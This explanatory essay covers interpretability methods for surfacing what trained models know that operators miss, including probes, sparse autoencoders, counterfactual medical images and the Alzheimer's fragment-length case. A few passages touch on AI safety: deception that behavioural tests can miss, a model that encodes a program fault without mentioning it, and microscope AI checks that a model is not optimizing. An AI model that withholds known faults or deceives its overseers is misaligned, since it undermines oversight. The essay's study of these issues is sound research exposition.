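# Using what an AI system has learned to show operators what they have overlooked

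## What a model may hold that its operators have missed

A neural network trained on enough data may encode regularities that nobody has described. Interpretability, the study of what such networks learn and why they behave as they do, offers ways to identify some of them. When the network is part of a system such as a car or a hospital scanner, these regularities may matter a good deal to the people who depend on it.

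For example, Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments that cells shed into the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, examined how Pleiades does this and found signs that it uses the length of the fragments. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment length alone. The simpler model reached an AUROC of 0.78, which means that, given one patient and one healthy person at random, it scores the patient higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The link is biologically plausible, because fragment patterns reflect, among other things, how a cell died, according to the trade publication GEN.

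A score of 0.78 in a pilot study is promising but well short of a diagnostic test. People often confuse whether a model holds something that humans have missed with whether showing it to people at work helps them do their jobs. The score bears only on the first question. Showing fragment lengths to a clinician may not help, because the clinician may misread them or already have a better test.

### Operators, environments and embeddings

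An *operator* is a person who runs, supervises or relies on a system while it works, such as a driver, a control-room crew member, a clinician or someone overseeing an AI agent. The *operating environment* is the part of the world that the system senses and acts in, including its hazards and regularities. *Overlooked information* is anything true and relevant that the operator does not know, does not notice in time, or cannot see on the existing display.

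A trained model turns each input into numbers, usually in several stages, before it produces an answer. The pattern of those internal numbers is the *learned representation*. The list of numbers for one input is its *embedding*, and it helps to think of the list as the coordinates of a point. Real embeddings often run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose, though, that a driving system uses just three, and that it assigns them to views of the road like this:

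| View of the road | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Dry, at noon | (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) |
| Wet, at noon | (0.7, 0.8, 0.3) |
| Dry, at night | (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) |

The numbers came out of training, and nobody decided what they stand for, but comparing the points gives some clues. Only the first number changes between the dry road and the wet one, so it tracks wetness or something that goes along with wetness. In a new view, the road looks dry to the driver, but its embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0.3), which is 0.1 from the wet road and 0.5 from the dry one. The camera may have picked up a faint sheen from a film of ice, or the lens may be dirty. The embedding alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and much of the work in this field goes into finding out.

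In real models, a property usually corresponds to a direction through the whole space, called a *concept vector*, rather than to a single coordinate. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes a model that represents a 4,096-pixel image of a letter with only 40 numbers. Subtracting the average embedding of some non-bold fonts from the average embedding of some bold ones gives a direction that makes other fonts bolder. As the strokes of a capital A thicken, the model also lowers the bar and keeps the enclosed space open, which makes the letter easier to read. The model inferred this rule from more than 50,000 fonts, without anyone programming it.

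### Who knows what

Professional type designers already followed the rule about enclosed space, so they had nothing to learn from the font model on that point, though an amateur might have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched a chess program for ideas that they could teach to grandmasters. They describe the general case with a diagram of two overlapping sets, human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M). Humans and machines share M∩H, only humans have H−M, and only machines have M−H. The preprint, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, credits the diagram to 2022 work by Been Kim, a co-author. In *Beyond interpretability*, a keynote at the ICLR conference, Kim argued for studying AI systems as scientific objects, with the ultimate goal of a language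 through which people could learn from them.

Some knowledge is shared by humans and machines. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human concepts from its internal numbers. As an example of knowledge that only the machine had, Schut and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. Humans also have knowledge that machines lack, such as what a doctor learns from talking to a patient that no scan contains.

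Better-than-human performance does not prove that M−H contains anything. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one possible source of such performance, along with knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge. People can learn little from a program that wins only by calculating further than its opponent. Even when there is something to learn, people may have no word for it. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue that people will have to coin new words for the machine concepts they need to learn.

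H, what humans know, is the difficult part of the scheme to estimate. Centuries of recorded play give researchers a decent estimate for chess, but medicine and road safety have no comparable record. Humans collectively also know a great deal that a particular operator doesn't know, or doesn't have in mind during a night shift. The findings useful to that operator therefore include more than M−H, what the model knows and humans don't, and it matters how each one was overlooked.

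Sometimes a model has learned a regularity that no human knows. Fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's was an example, if Goodfire is right to call it a new class of marker. In these cases operators have to learn the regularity from the display, so they need examples, comparisons and time to study them, preferably away from the job. The display should include only findings that have survived some checking.

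More often, the operator knows the pattern but fails to notice that it applies now. A driver may know that a child can follow a ball into the road and still not see the ball. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describe a related failure, the error of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the automation gave no alert. A brief cue at the right place and moment helps, while explaining the pattern would only waste seconds.

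Operators also miss information that they would notice and understand if the display showed it. For example, a car may measure wheel slip continuously but have no dashboard indicator for it. The remedy is a new indicator that is always in view, rather than a lesson or an alarm.

A finding can move between these cases over time. Once clinicians know what fragment length means, they only need the laboratory report to include it. The worst mismatch is probably an alarm for a pattern that nobody has explained to the operator, who then has to work out what the alarm means while the hazard approaches.

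### Outputs and internals

Designers also have to decide which part of the model to show people. They usually choose the output, such as a diagnosis, a warning or a recommended route. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that people deal with AI today almost entirely through prompts and outputs. An output may be correct and useful without showing the operator the regularity behind it. For example, a patient's risk score does not reveal that fragment length matters.

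The alternative is to show some of the model's internals, which people do for two purposes. One is to learn about the world, as in the Alzheimer's case, where the model is a tool for learning about blood. The other is to learn about the model itself. Huang and colleagues, for example, imagine a hiring manager who inspects a résumé-screening system to see whether it relies on applicants' names. Most work for AI safety has this purpose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey it as a way to evaluate, predict and control what models do, on the grounds that tests of behaviour alone can miss sophisticated failures such as deception.

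Auditing a model and learning about the world from it call for different standards of proof. Carter and Nielsen mention face-generating models in which the direction for "more smile" also made faces look more feminine, because the training data had more smiling women than smiling men. That is a sound finding about the models and the photographs, but a poor basis for a claim about how much women and men smile. Someone who studies a model's internals to learn about the world has to rule out such effects of the training data, whereas an auditor wants to find them.

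A language model may encode the fact that a program contains a fault and yet not mention it. Researchers call the problem of recovering such facts eliciting latent knowledge. An overseer who recovers them learns about both the program and the model. Operators have so far had little access to this knowledge. Huang and colleagues mapped the existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors and few support lay users.

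### Situation awareness and transparency

The display's value to an operator depends on what the operator understands after seeing it. Human-factors researchers call this understanding *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's 1995 account treats it as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, with three levels: perception of the elements that matter, comprehension of what they mean together, and projection of what will happen next.

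A driver is coming up behind a cyclist on a street lined with parked cars. She perceives the cyclist and, a little further on, a parked car with someone in the driver's seat. She comprehends that the door may open into the cyclist's path. She projects that the cyclist would then swerve into her lane about as she draws level, so she eases off the accelerator. If she had missed the person in the seat, she would not have anticipated the door opening or the swerve. A highlight around the parked car would help her perceive it but leave comprehension and projection to her. Researchers can examine these three levels separately, for instance by freezing a simulated drive and asking the driver what she knows.

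Chen and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, built on Endsley's levels to say what an interface should show about an autonomous agent. *Automation transparency* means designing an interface so that operators can observe an automated system's state, reasoning and expected results. Their model of it has three tiers. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. The third covers predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. For an unmanned vehicle, the first tier might show that it plans to take the eastern track, the second that the shorter northern track is boggy, and the third that it should arrive in twelve minutes, give or take three.

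The tiers resemble Endsley's levels, but they describe what the interface provides about the agent, whereas Endsley's levels describe what the operator knows about the whole situation. Each of Endsley's levels also builds on the one below, while Chen and colleagues do not think every tier is always necessary. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also do not expect transparency to raise trust, since trust ought to fall if the agent is shown to be unreliable. They do expect the extra information to add to the operator's workload, at least in part. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018), extends the scheme to transparency in both directions, on the view that agents are turning from tools into teammates.

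The scheme can leave out information that operators have overlooked. It covers the agent's plans and reasons, so the display shows a fact about the environment mainly when the current plan depends on it. The operator learns about the bog because the vehicle is avoiding it. If the model has learned a regularity that doesn't affect the current plan, the scheme has no obvious tier for it, even if the operator would like to know about it.

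AI agents that revise their plans and even their goals as they work add another difficulty. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that an understanding reached with such an agent may not last, and that repeated updating may widen a divergence between human and machine that it ought to close. The paper is a theoretical commentary and reports no experiment on this point, but it suggests that a display that works for a fixed system may need retesting once the system can change.

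### Microscopes and the order of the work

The ambition to learn from models, and not just delegate to them, owes much to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to augment human intellect. Carter and Nielsen applied this idea to machine learning. They contrast outsourcing thought, where a person asks the machine a question and takes the answer, with changing the representations that people think with, as Descartes did when he showed how to express geometry in algebra. They acknowledged how far their own examples fell short. The font tool lets a user benefit from the rule about enclosed space, but the rule stays implicit in the model.

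Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, proposed a more radical version of this idea. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes the proposal, called *microscope AI*, in which people train a model, study what it has learned, and do the acting themselves. For example, people ordinarily use Google Translate for its translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides the process into two steps. Developers first train a predictive model while using interpretability tools to verify that it is not performing optimization, meaning that it is not searching for ways to achieve some end of its own. They then use the same kind of tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people use those findings to make decisions.

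This approach is attractive because a system that takes no actions avoids many of the dangers of one that does. The objections are serious, and Hubinger raises most of them himself. It may be impossible to separate prediction from optimization cleanly, because a model that can predict the best move for someone else must in some sense search for it. Human understanding is also slow. It may be enough for a few important decisions, but not for fine motor control or for routine choices too numerous to pay a person to make. Olah himself thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. He also conjectured that models become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, then harder as they exceed it and their concepts become unfamiliar to us. If so, the findings that humans most lack will tend to be the hardest to interpret.

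Operators rarely use an AI system only to study what it has learned. The system usually brakes, steers or raises alarms as well. Researchers can still study the trained model for what it contains about its surroundings. They first extract a candidate finding from the model, then check that it is true of the environment and new to the operators. Designers then choose a display that suits the way operators came to overlook the finding. Experimenters test whether people with the display understand their situation better than people without it, and someone monitors for harm, since a display that draws attention to one hazard may draw it away from another. Skipping the check that a finding is true is especially risky. Models often pick up *shortcuts*, cues that predict the answer in the training data but have no bearing on the real question, and operators will learn something false from a clear,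 persuasive display of one.

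## Drawing out what the model has learned

How to extract a finding from a model depends on whether anyone knows in advance what to look for. If an engineer wants to know whether a driving system registers wet roads, they only need a way to read that property from the model. But if they want to know why the system keeps slowing down at one dry-looking junction, the answer may be something they have never thought of.

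In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the concept as an input to the method when the researcher names a property, and as an output when the researcher asks an open question. An "unknown" in this sense may be a familiar concept. Everyone knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. An open search will therefore find many things that some people already know, but that may still be new to an operator.

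Open searches matter most where few patterns have been named. Proteins, for example, contain short functional patterns called motifs, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a standard database listed only about 350 of them as of 2025. A tool that learns from those 350 is poorly suited to finding new ones.

### Reading a named property with a probe

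A *probe* is a small model that reads one chosen property from another model's internal numbers. To build one, researchers freeze the original model so that nothing in it changes. They run labelled examples through it, say a few thousand views of roads that somebody has marked as wet or dry, and record the embedding of each. Then they fit the probe to predict the label from the embedding. The most common kind is linear:

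*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *h* is the embedding, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into the probability *p*. Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* is high for wet roads and low for dry ones.

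Suppose that fitting gives *w* = (10, 0, 0) and *b* = −4 for the imaginary driving system with three-number embeddings. The dry road at noon, (0.1, 0.8, 0.3), gets a total of 10 × 0.1 − 4 = −3, which σ turns into a 0.05 probability of "wet". The wet road, whose first number is 0.7, gets 3, or a probability of 0.95. The view that looked dry to the driver, with a first number of 0.6, gets 2, or 0.88. The time of day makes no difference because its weight is zero. The weights also serve as a concept vector, since moving an embedding in the direction of *w* raises the probability of "wet".

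Researchers then test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it. They keep the probe simple because a large network might itself compute the property from partial information in the embedding, and its success would then reveal little about the original model.

Even a good linear probe shows only that the property can be read from the model, not that the model uses it. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, makes a similar point about attention weights in protein models. These weights often link parts of a protein that lie close together in three dimensions, but that does not prove that the models rely on structure for their predictions.

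### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Researchers can sometimes read facts about the environment from a trained model that no sensor reported. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. An agent had to reach a point given only as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It had no camera or sense of touch, only a reading of how far it had moved and turned. Its memory was a set of internal numbers that was reset at the start of each episode. The agents reached the goal about 95% of the time in houses that were new to them, and spent most of each trip close to a wall.

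An agent that follows walls needs to detect when it hits one. A linear probe on the agents' memory distinguished collisions from other moves with 98% accuracy on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers refitted the probe with a penalty that favours few weights and kept only the ten most heavily weighted of the 3,072 neurons, accuracy was still 96%. The agents had no collision sensor, but an unusual change of position after a move forward is a good sign of a wall, and they had evidently learned to detect this during training.

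Recovering a map took more than a linear probe, so the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, marking which spots were free to walk on. The network drew only areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by *intersection over union*, the area covered by both the plan and the real layout divided by the area covered by either. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an agent with random, untrained weights.

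A score of 32.5% is well short of a usable floor plan; two equal squares that overlap by half would score 33%. The comparison with the untrained agent is more informative, because the drawing network had learned what houses usually look like and could have drawn plausible rooms from that knowledge alone. For instance, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that such guesses also draw on general knowledge of houses, so the agent's memory is necessary for the maps but not sufficient.

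Transplanting the memory into another agent gave stronger evidence than the floor plans, because it showed that an agent can steer by the memory, not just that a researcher can read spatial information from it. Once an agent had reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent, trained to start with such a memory, and sent the second agent on the same trip. Path efficiency, which compares the route taken with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, rose from 62.9% to 85.0%. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

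The agents largely forgot their detours, so a display that showed such a map to a robot's supervisor would be least reliable about side trips. The researchers also looked for maps in agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of any. They suspect that agents with better senses can get by on simpler strategies. The study shows that a system can build a map without anyone asking it to, but since most real robots have cameras, it gives little reason to assume that a particular robot has built one.

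### Grouping embeddings and naming the groups

When the question is open, there is no property to label, so researchers look for structure in the embeddings. The simplest way is clustering, which groups neighbouring points. Inputs with similar properties have embeddings that lie close together, as *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains. In *k*-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, the researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres at random, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

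The algorithm only numbers the groups, so experts have to name them. A sensible procedure is to show several experts, separately, examples from the middle of a group next to examples from neighbouring groups, and ask what the first set has in common. If their answers agree, another expert should be able to sort new examples using only the name. A group that nobody can name may be noise, or it may be a regularity that people have no word for yet.

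Wijmans and colleagues plotted their ten collision neurons in two dimensions and found four groups: one of collisions, one of forward steps that met no obstacle, and two of turns. The groups were easy to label because the simulator records what the agent did at every step. Medical images have no such record, so someone has to look at them to label the groups. Researchers who grouped patches of colon-cancer slides in this way found an overlooked pattern of tumour cells lying next to fat.

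Clustering normally puts each input into a single group, which is a drawback when inputs share several properties. A wet road at night belongs with both the wet roads and the night roads, but the algorithm will group it by whichever property affects the embedding more. In a hospital's data, the property with the largest effect may be which laboratory stained the slide. A faint property spread thinly across all the groups may never get a group of its own.

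### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large learned set, so a single input can have several properties at once. Researchers turned to it because the individual neurons of a language model tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), for example, the autoencoder converts 320 numbers from a small protein model into 10,240 features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The method relies on each sentence, picture or stretch of protein involving only a few concepts, even if the data as a whole involves a great many.

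The network has two halves. An encoder turns the embedding *x* into the features *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from those features. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and their rebuilt versions. Without this term the network could ignore its input. The second term adds up the sizes of all the feature values, so every active feature increases the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of this second term, and a higher λ leaves fewer features active.

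Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds the wet road, (0.7, 0.8, 0.3), as (0.6, 0.8, 0.3). It uses two active features with values of 0.6 and 0.8, and a fixed offset supplies the last number. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, and the feature values add up to 1.4. A third feature with a value of 0.1 would remove the error but raise the sum to 1.5. If λ is 0.05, adding this feature lowers the loss from 0.08 to 0.075, so training favours it. If λ is 0.2, adding it raises the loss from 0.29 to 0.30, so training favours keeping the small error.

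Many recent versions replace the second term with a limit. In this design, called TopK, the encoder keeps the *K* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a TopK version that expands 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features and keeps 64 active for each residue, or building block, of a protein.

Researchers then name the features. People can look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they share, but few teams can do this for 16,384 features. Instead, researchers usually give a language model some inputs with high values for the feature and some with low values, and ask it how they differ. To test the description, a language model marks whether further examples fit it, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. In the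 enzyme work, GPT-5 described all 16,384 features and assigned 2,984 of them to the sites where proteins bind other molecules. Newer methods turn a model's activations directly into sentences.

Automatic naming is less suited to discovery. A language model bases its descriptions on what people have already written, so a feature that tracks something new will probably get the nearest familiar label. Features whose descriptions score badly therefore deserve particular attention from anyone looking for overlooked information.

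Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed reception. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations with unfavorable results. In one, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built directly on the language model's internal activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. Because of results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the technique a lower priority.

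Peng and colleagues accept these results but point out that every task started from a named concept. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage on such tasks because its reconstruction loses some of what the original numbers contain, but researchers cannot use a probe to find a concept that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues cite work on news headlines in which researchers picked out the features that predicted readers' engagement and turned them into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful. An unreliable feature also does less damage in an open search, because once researchers have drawn a concept from it, they can label the data for that concept directly and test it without the autoencoder.

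When operators have overlooked information, finding the right concept often takes most of the effort. Some researchers would reply that the most important problems involve concepts people can already name. That may be true of controlling a chatbot's behaviour, but it is less convincing here.

Two other limits apply to open searches as well. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same autoencoder can recover very different features from the same data if training starts from a different random seed, so a property missing from one run may still be in the model, and a feature that appears in only one run deserves suspicion. The model may also never have learned what researchers hope to find. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports such a result for Geneformer and scGPT,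 two models of gene activity in single cells.

### From features to a possible sign of Alzheimer's

To learn about the world from a model's features, researchers have to connect them to something measured outside the model. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, does this by collecting embeddings of DNA sequences, training a sparse autoencoder on them, and fitting regressions between the resulting features and outside measurements such as experimental results. The paper describes this part of the library as an initial step, not yet a fully validated tool for discovery.

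Goodfire's study of Pleiades shows why a probe is sometimes not enough. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA sequences that included methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that helps control which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the embeddings of a person's many DNA fragments into a single prediction. The classifier was trained on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

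Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to depend on methylation. Probes on the model's last layer could predict both methylation and fragment length accurately, so they did not show which one the classifier was using.

Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much a slight change in each feature's activation would change the classifier's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

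When reduced to three dimensions, the embeddings lay along a U-shaped curve, ordered by fragment length. The curvature changed at certain lengths, some of which biologists already considered significant. One was 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around a single protein spool plus the short stretch that links it to the next. Goodfire used the curve to choose size ranges for the next step.

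That step did not use Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478. With only 81 people, many of these would separate patients from healthy people by chance, so Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only the measures that were useful in at least 90 of them. The simple model that scored 0.78 uses the eleven measures that remained. The test group was 25 people from a different study.

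On the same test, a model that used only methylation scored 0.55, and one that used estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54, both close to guessing. Combining all three kinds of measure raised the score to 0.84. The combined model scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which suggests it was not detecting brain disease in general.

With 25 people in the test, the 95% confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, overlap too much to establish which signal is better. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The test group differed from the training group in age and method of diagnosis, which eases this concern, but a confounder could still affect both groups. All of this is the company's own account, and it described validation in larger groups as under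 way. The case does support Goodfire's more modest claim that interpretability can help researchers decide which of a vast number of hypotheses to test first.

Protein research offers a similar case at an earlier stage. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied a sparse autoencoder to a model that predicts how well nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Experts interpreted the extracted features by hand. Some features associated with high stability matched known causes, such as the chemical bonds that hold a protein's folds together. Others pointed to residues that nobody had described as stabilising. The paper describes these residues as candidates. Confirming them would require making altered proteins and heating them.

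### Counterfactual images and StylEx

Some findings are easier to see than to describe. A *saliency map*, a heat map of the input regions that most affected a model's output, can direct a doctor to the edge of an eyelid, but it doesn't show whether the edge's colour, texture or thickness mattered. A viewer can find that out by comparing the input with a *counterfactual image*, a generated copy altered just enough to change the model's output.

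Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a method called StylEx on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They chose eight prediction tasks. Doctors routinely do some of these, such as spotting a cataract, but have no training in others, such as telling a person's sex from the retina. The method has four stages:

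1. Train a classifier on the task. If it does well on new images, they presumably contain a relevant signal.
2. Train an image generator with the classifier as a guide. The generator has to reproduce each image closely enough that the classifier responds to the copy as it did to the original. A generator that aimed only at realism might leave out a faint cue that the classifier depends on.
3. Search the generator's internal controls. The software turns each control up and down, measures how far the classifier's prediction moves, and keeps the ones that move it most across many images.
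4. Show the surviving controls, now called attributes, to a panel of experts, as pairs of pictures with the attribute increased and decreased.

The panel consisted of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in the type of image (an ophthalmologist for eyes, a cardiothoracic radiologist for chests). The specialist described what changed in the pictures. The whole panel then discussed why the change might help the classifier, compared it with the medical literature, and listed hypotheses for later studies to test. Mengaldo recommends this kind of comparison for science generally in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*. If the experts and the machine agree, they have found nothing new but have more reason to trust the machine, and any disagreement may be something to investigate.

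Many attributes were familiar, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. These served as a check that the method could find real signs. Others were more surprising:

- Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suspected disease of the oil glands along the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes.
- More visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Earlier research had pointed the other way. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the dataset.
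- Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female.

Telling a possible sign of diabetes from make-up takes knowledge that the pictures don't contain. Some of that knowledge is social, so Lang and colleagues argue against leaving the review to engineers and doctors alone. The eyelid finding also came from a blood sugar classifier that scored only 0.70, below the researchers' target of about 0.8 or better. They warn against using eyelid colour by itself to screen patients.

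### Diffusion models and their readers

StylEx uses a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that can be unstable to train. More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. To make a counterfactual, the software can add noise to a real image and then remove it, using a classifier to steer each step towards the other classification.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. At each step, the diffusion model pulls the image towards realism, the classifier pulls it towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a third term keeps it close to the original. If the third term is too strong, traces of disease remain in the "healthy" version, and if it is too weak, the patient's blood vessels change as well.

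An ordinary classifier was a poor guide because it often accepted changes that people could barely see. A classifier trained to resist such changes produced clear lesions but less accurate diagnoses, so the researchers combined the two.

They then showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal photographs, two real and one generated, and asked them to pick out the generated one. The participants succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. When the images came from an older method for making counterfactuals, the ophthalmologists picked out the generated one about 90% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed disease that called for referral. They were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones, which suggests that the added and removed lesions made medical sense. However, the generated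 images in the second test were only those that had fooled more than five people in the first. The method was also less convincing on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where experts spotted the generated images more often than chance.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar tool, MoPaDi, for microscope images of tumours. It encodes a small tile of tissue as 512 numbers, shifts them in the direction that changes the classifier's output, and generates a new tile from the shifted numbers. In one of the main tests, the classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers. As MoPaDi shifted tiles towards "high instability", their orderly glands disappeared, and solid growth, mucus and immune cells increased. Pathologists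 already associated these changes with the condition, so the test revealed no new sign of it, but it did confirm that the classifier had learned something sensible.

Four raters, three of them pathologists, looked at 300 tiles from several tasks. Half the tiles were generated, and the raters took 41.7% of those for real. The researchers also gave the instability counterfactuals to three independent classifiers, each built on a different pathology model, and the outputs of all three moved in the intended direction. This check is valuable because MoPaDi's own classifier works from MoPaDi's encoding, so the two could share a peculiarity. It can't rule out a bias in the data, since all the classifiers learned from the same patients.

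One such bias was already visible in some counterfactuals, which changed colour in ways that reflected how different hospitals stain their slides. To measure its effect, the researchers made hybrid images that combined the structure of one version with the staining of the other. When MoPaDi pushed tiles towards high instability, the classifier's raw score rose by a median of 8.9 points. Tissue structure contributed about 7.4 and staining about 1.1. The split is approximate because software cannot separate stain from structure perfectly, but it suggests that the classifier relied mainly on tissue structure.

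*Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) warns that explanations produced after the fact can create a false sense of understanding. Realism adds to this risk because a generated image that a pathologist takes for real is especially persuasive. The image still shows only what changes one classifier's prediction, and the classifier may be wrong about the disease.

### Choosing a method

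A team's choice depends on its question and its resources. Labels are often the scarcest resource, followed by the time of experts who can interpret a group, a feature or a pair of pictures.

| Method | Labels | Access to the model | Expert time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Many, for the chosen property | Internal numbers | Little, once the labels exist | Anything nobody thought to ask about, and properties that do not follow a single direction |
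| Clustering | None | Embeddings only | Moderate: someone must name each group | Faint properties, and properties that cut across groups |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but outcome data to pick out useful features | Internal numbers for a very large set of inputs, and gradients to see which features drive a verdict | Heavy, unless a language model names the features | Details lost in reconstruction, and features that only another random seed would produce |
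| Counterfactual images | Enough to train the classifier | The classifier's outputs, usually its gradients or internal numbers, and a large set of similar images | Heavy: a panel must interpret each attribute | Cues that the generator cannot draw, and anything that is not visible in an image |

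## Checking that a finding is real and new to the operators

Suppose engineers find a feature in a driving system's internal numbers that becomes active at one dry-looking junction on winter mornings, and they suspect it tracks black ice. Before they add an ice symbol to the dashboard, they should consider six possible problems. The feature may track something else that occurred alongside ice in the training data. The picture that convinced them may reflect the visualization method more than the model. The system may hold the information without using it, or use it and be wrong about the road. The match with ice may be a coincidence, since they looked at thousands of features. Or every driver in town may already know that the junction gets icy.

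Doing the checks in roughly that order makes sense because the early ones need little beyond the model and its data, while the last one needs a record of what operators thought at the time.

### Shortcuts

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was watching his questioners, who unintentionally relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found image classifiers that succeeded in much the same way. They compared two classifiers that did well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. On pictures of horses, saliency maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider. Maps for an older kind of classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming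 their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also had a shortcut, which took longer to find. The researchers had looked through its maps by hand and noticed nothing wrong. They found the shortcut only when software grouped the maps for a whole class of pictures. The network was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges, added only to make the pictures square.

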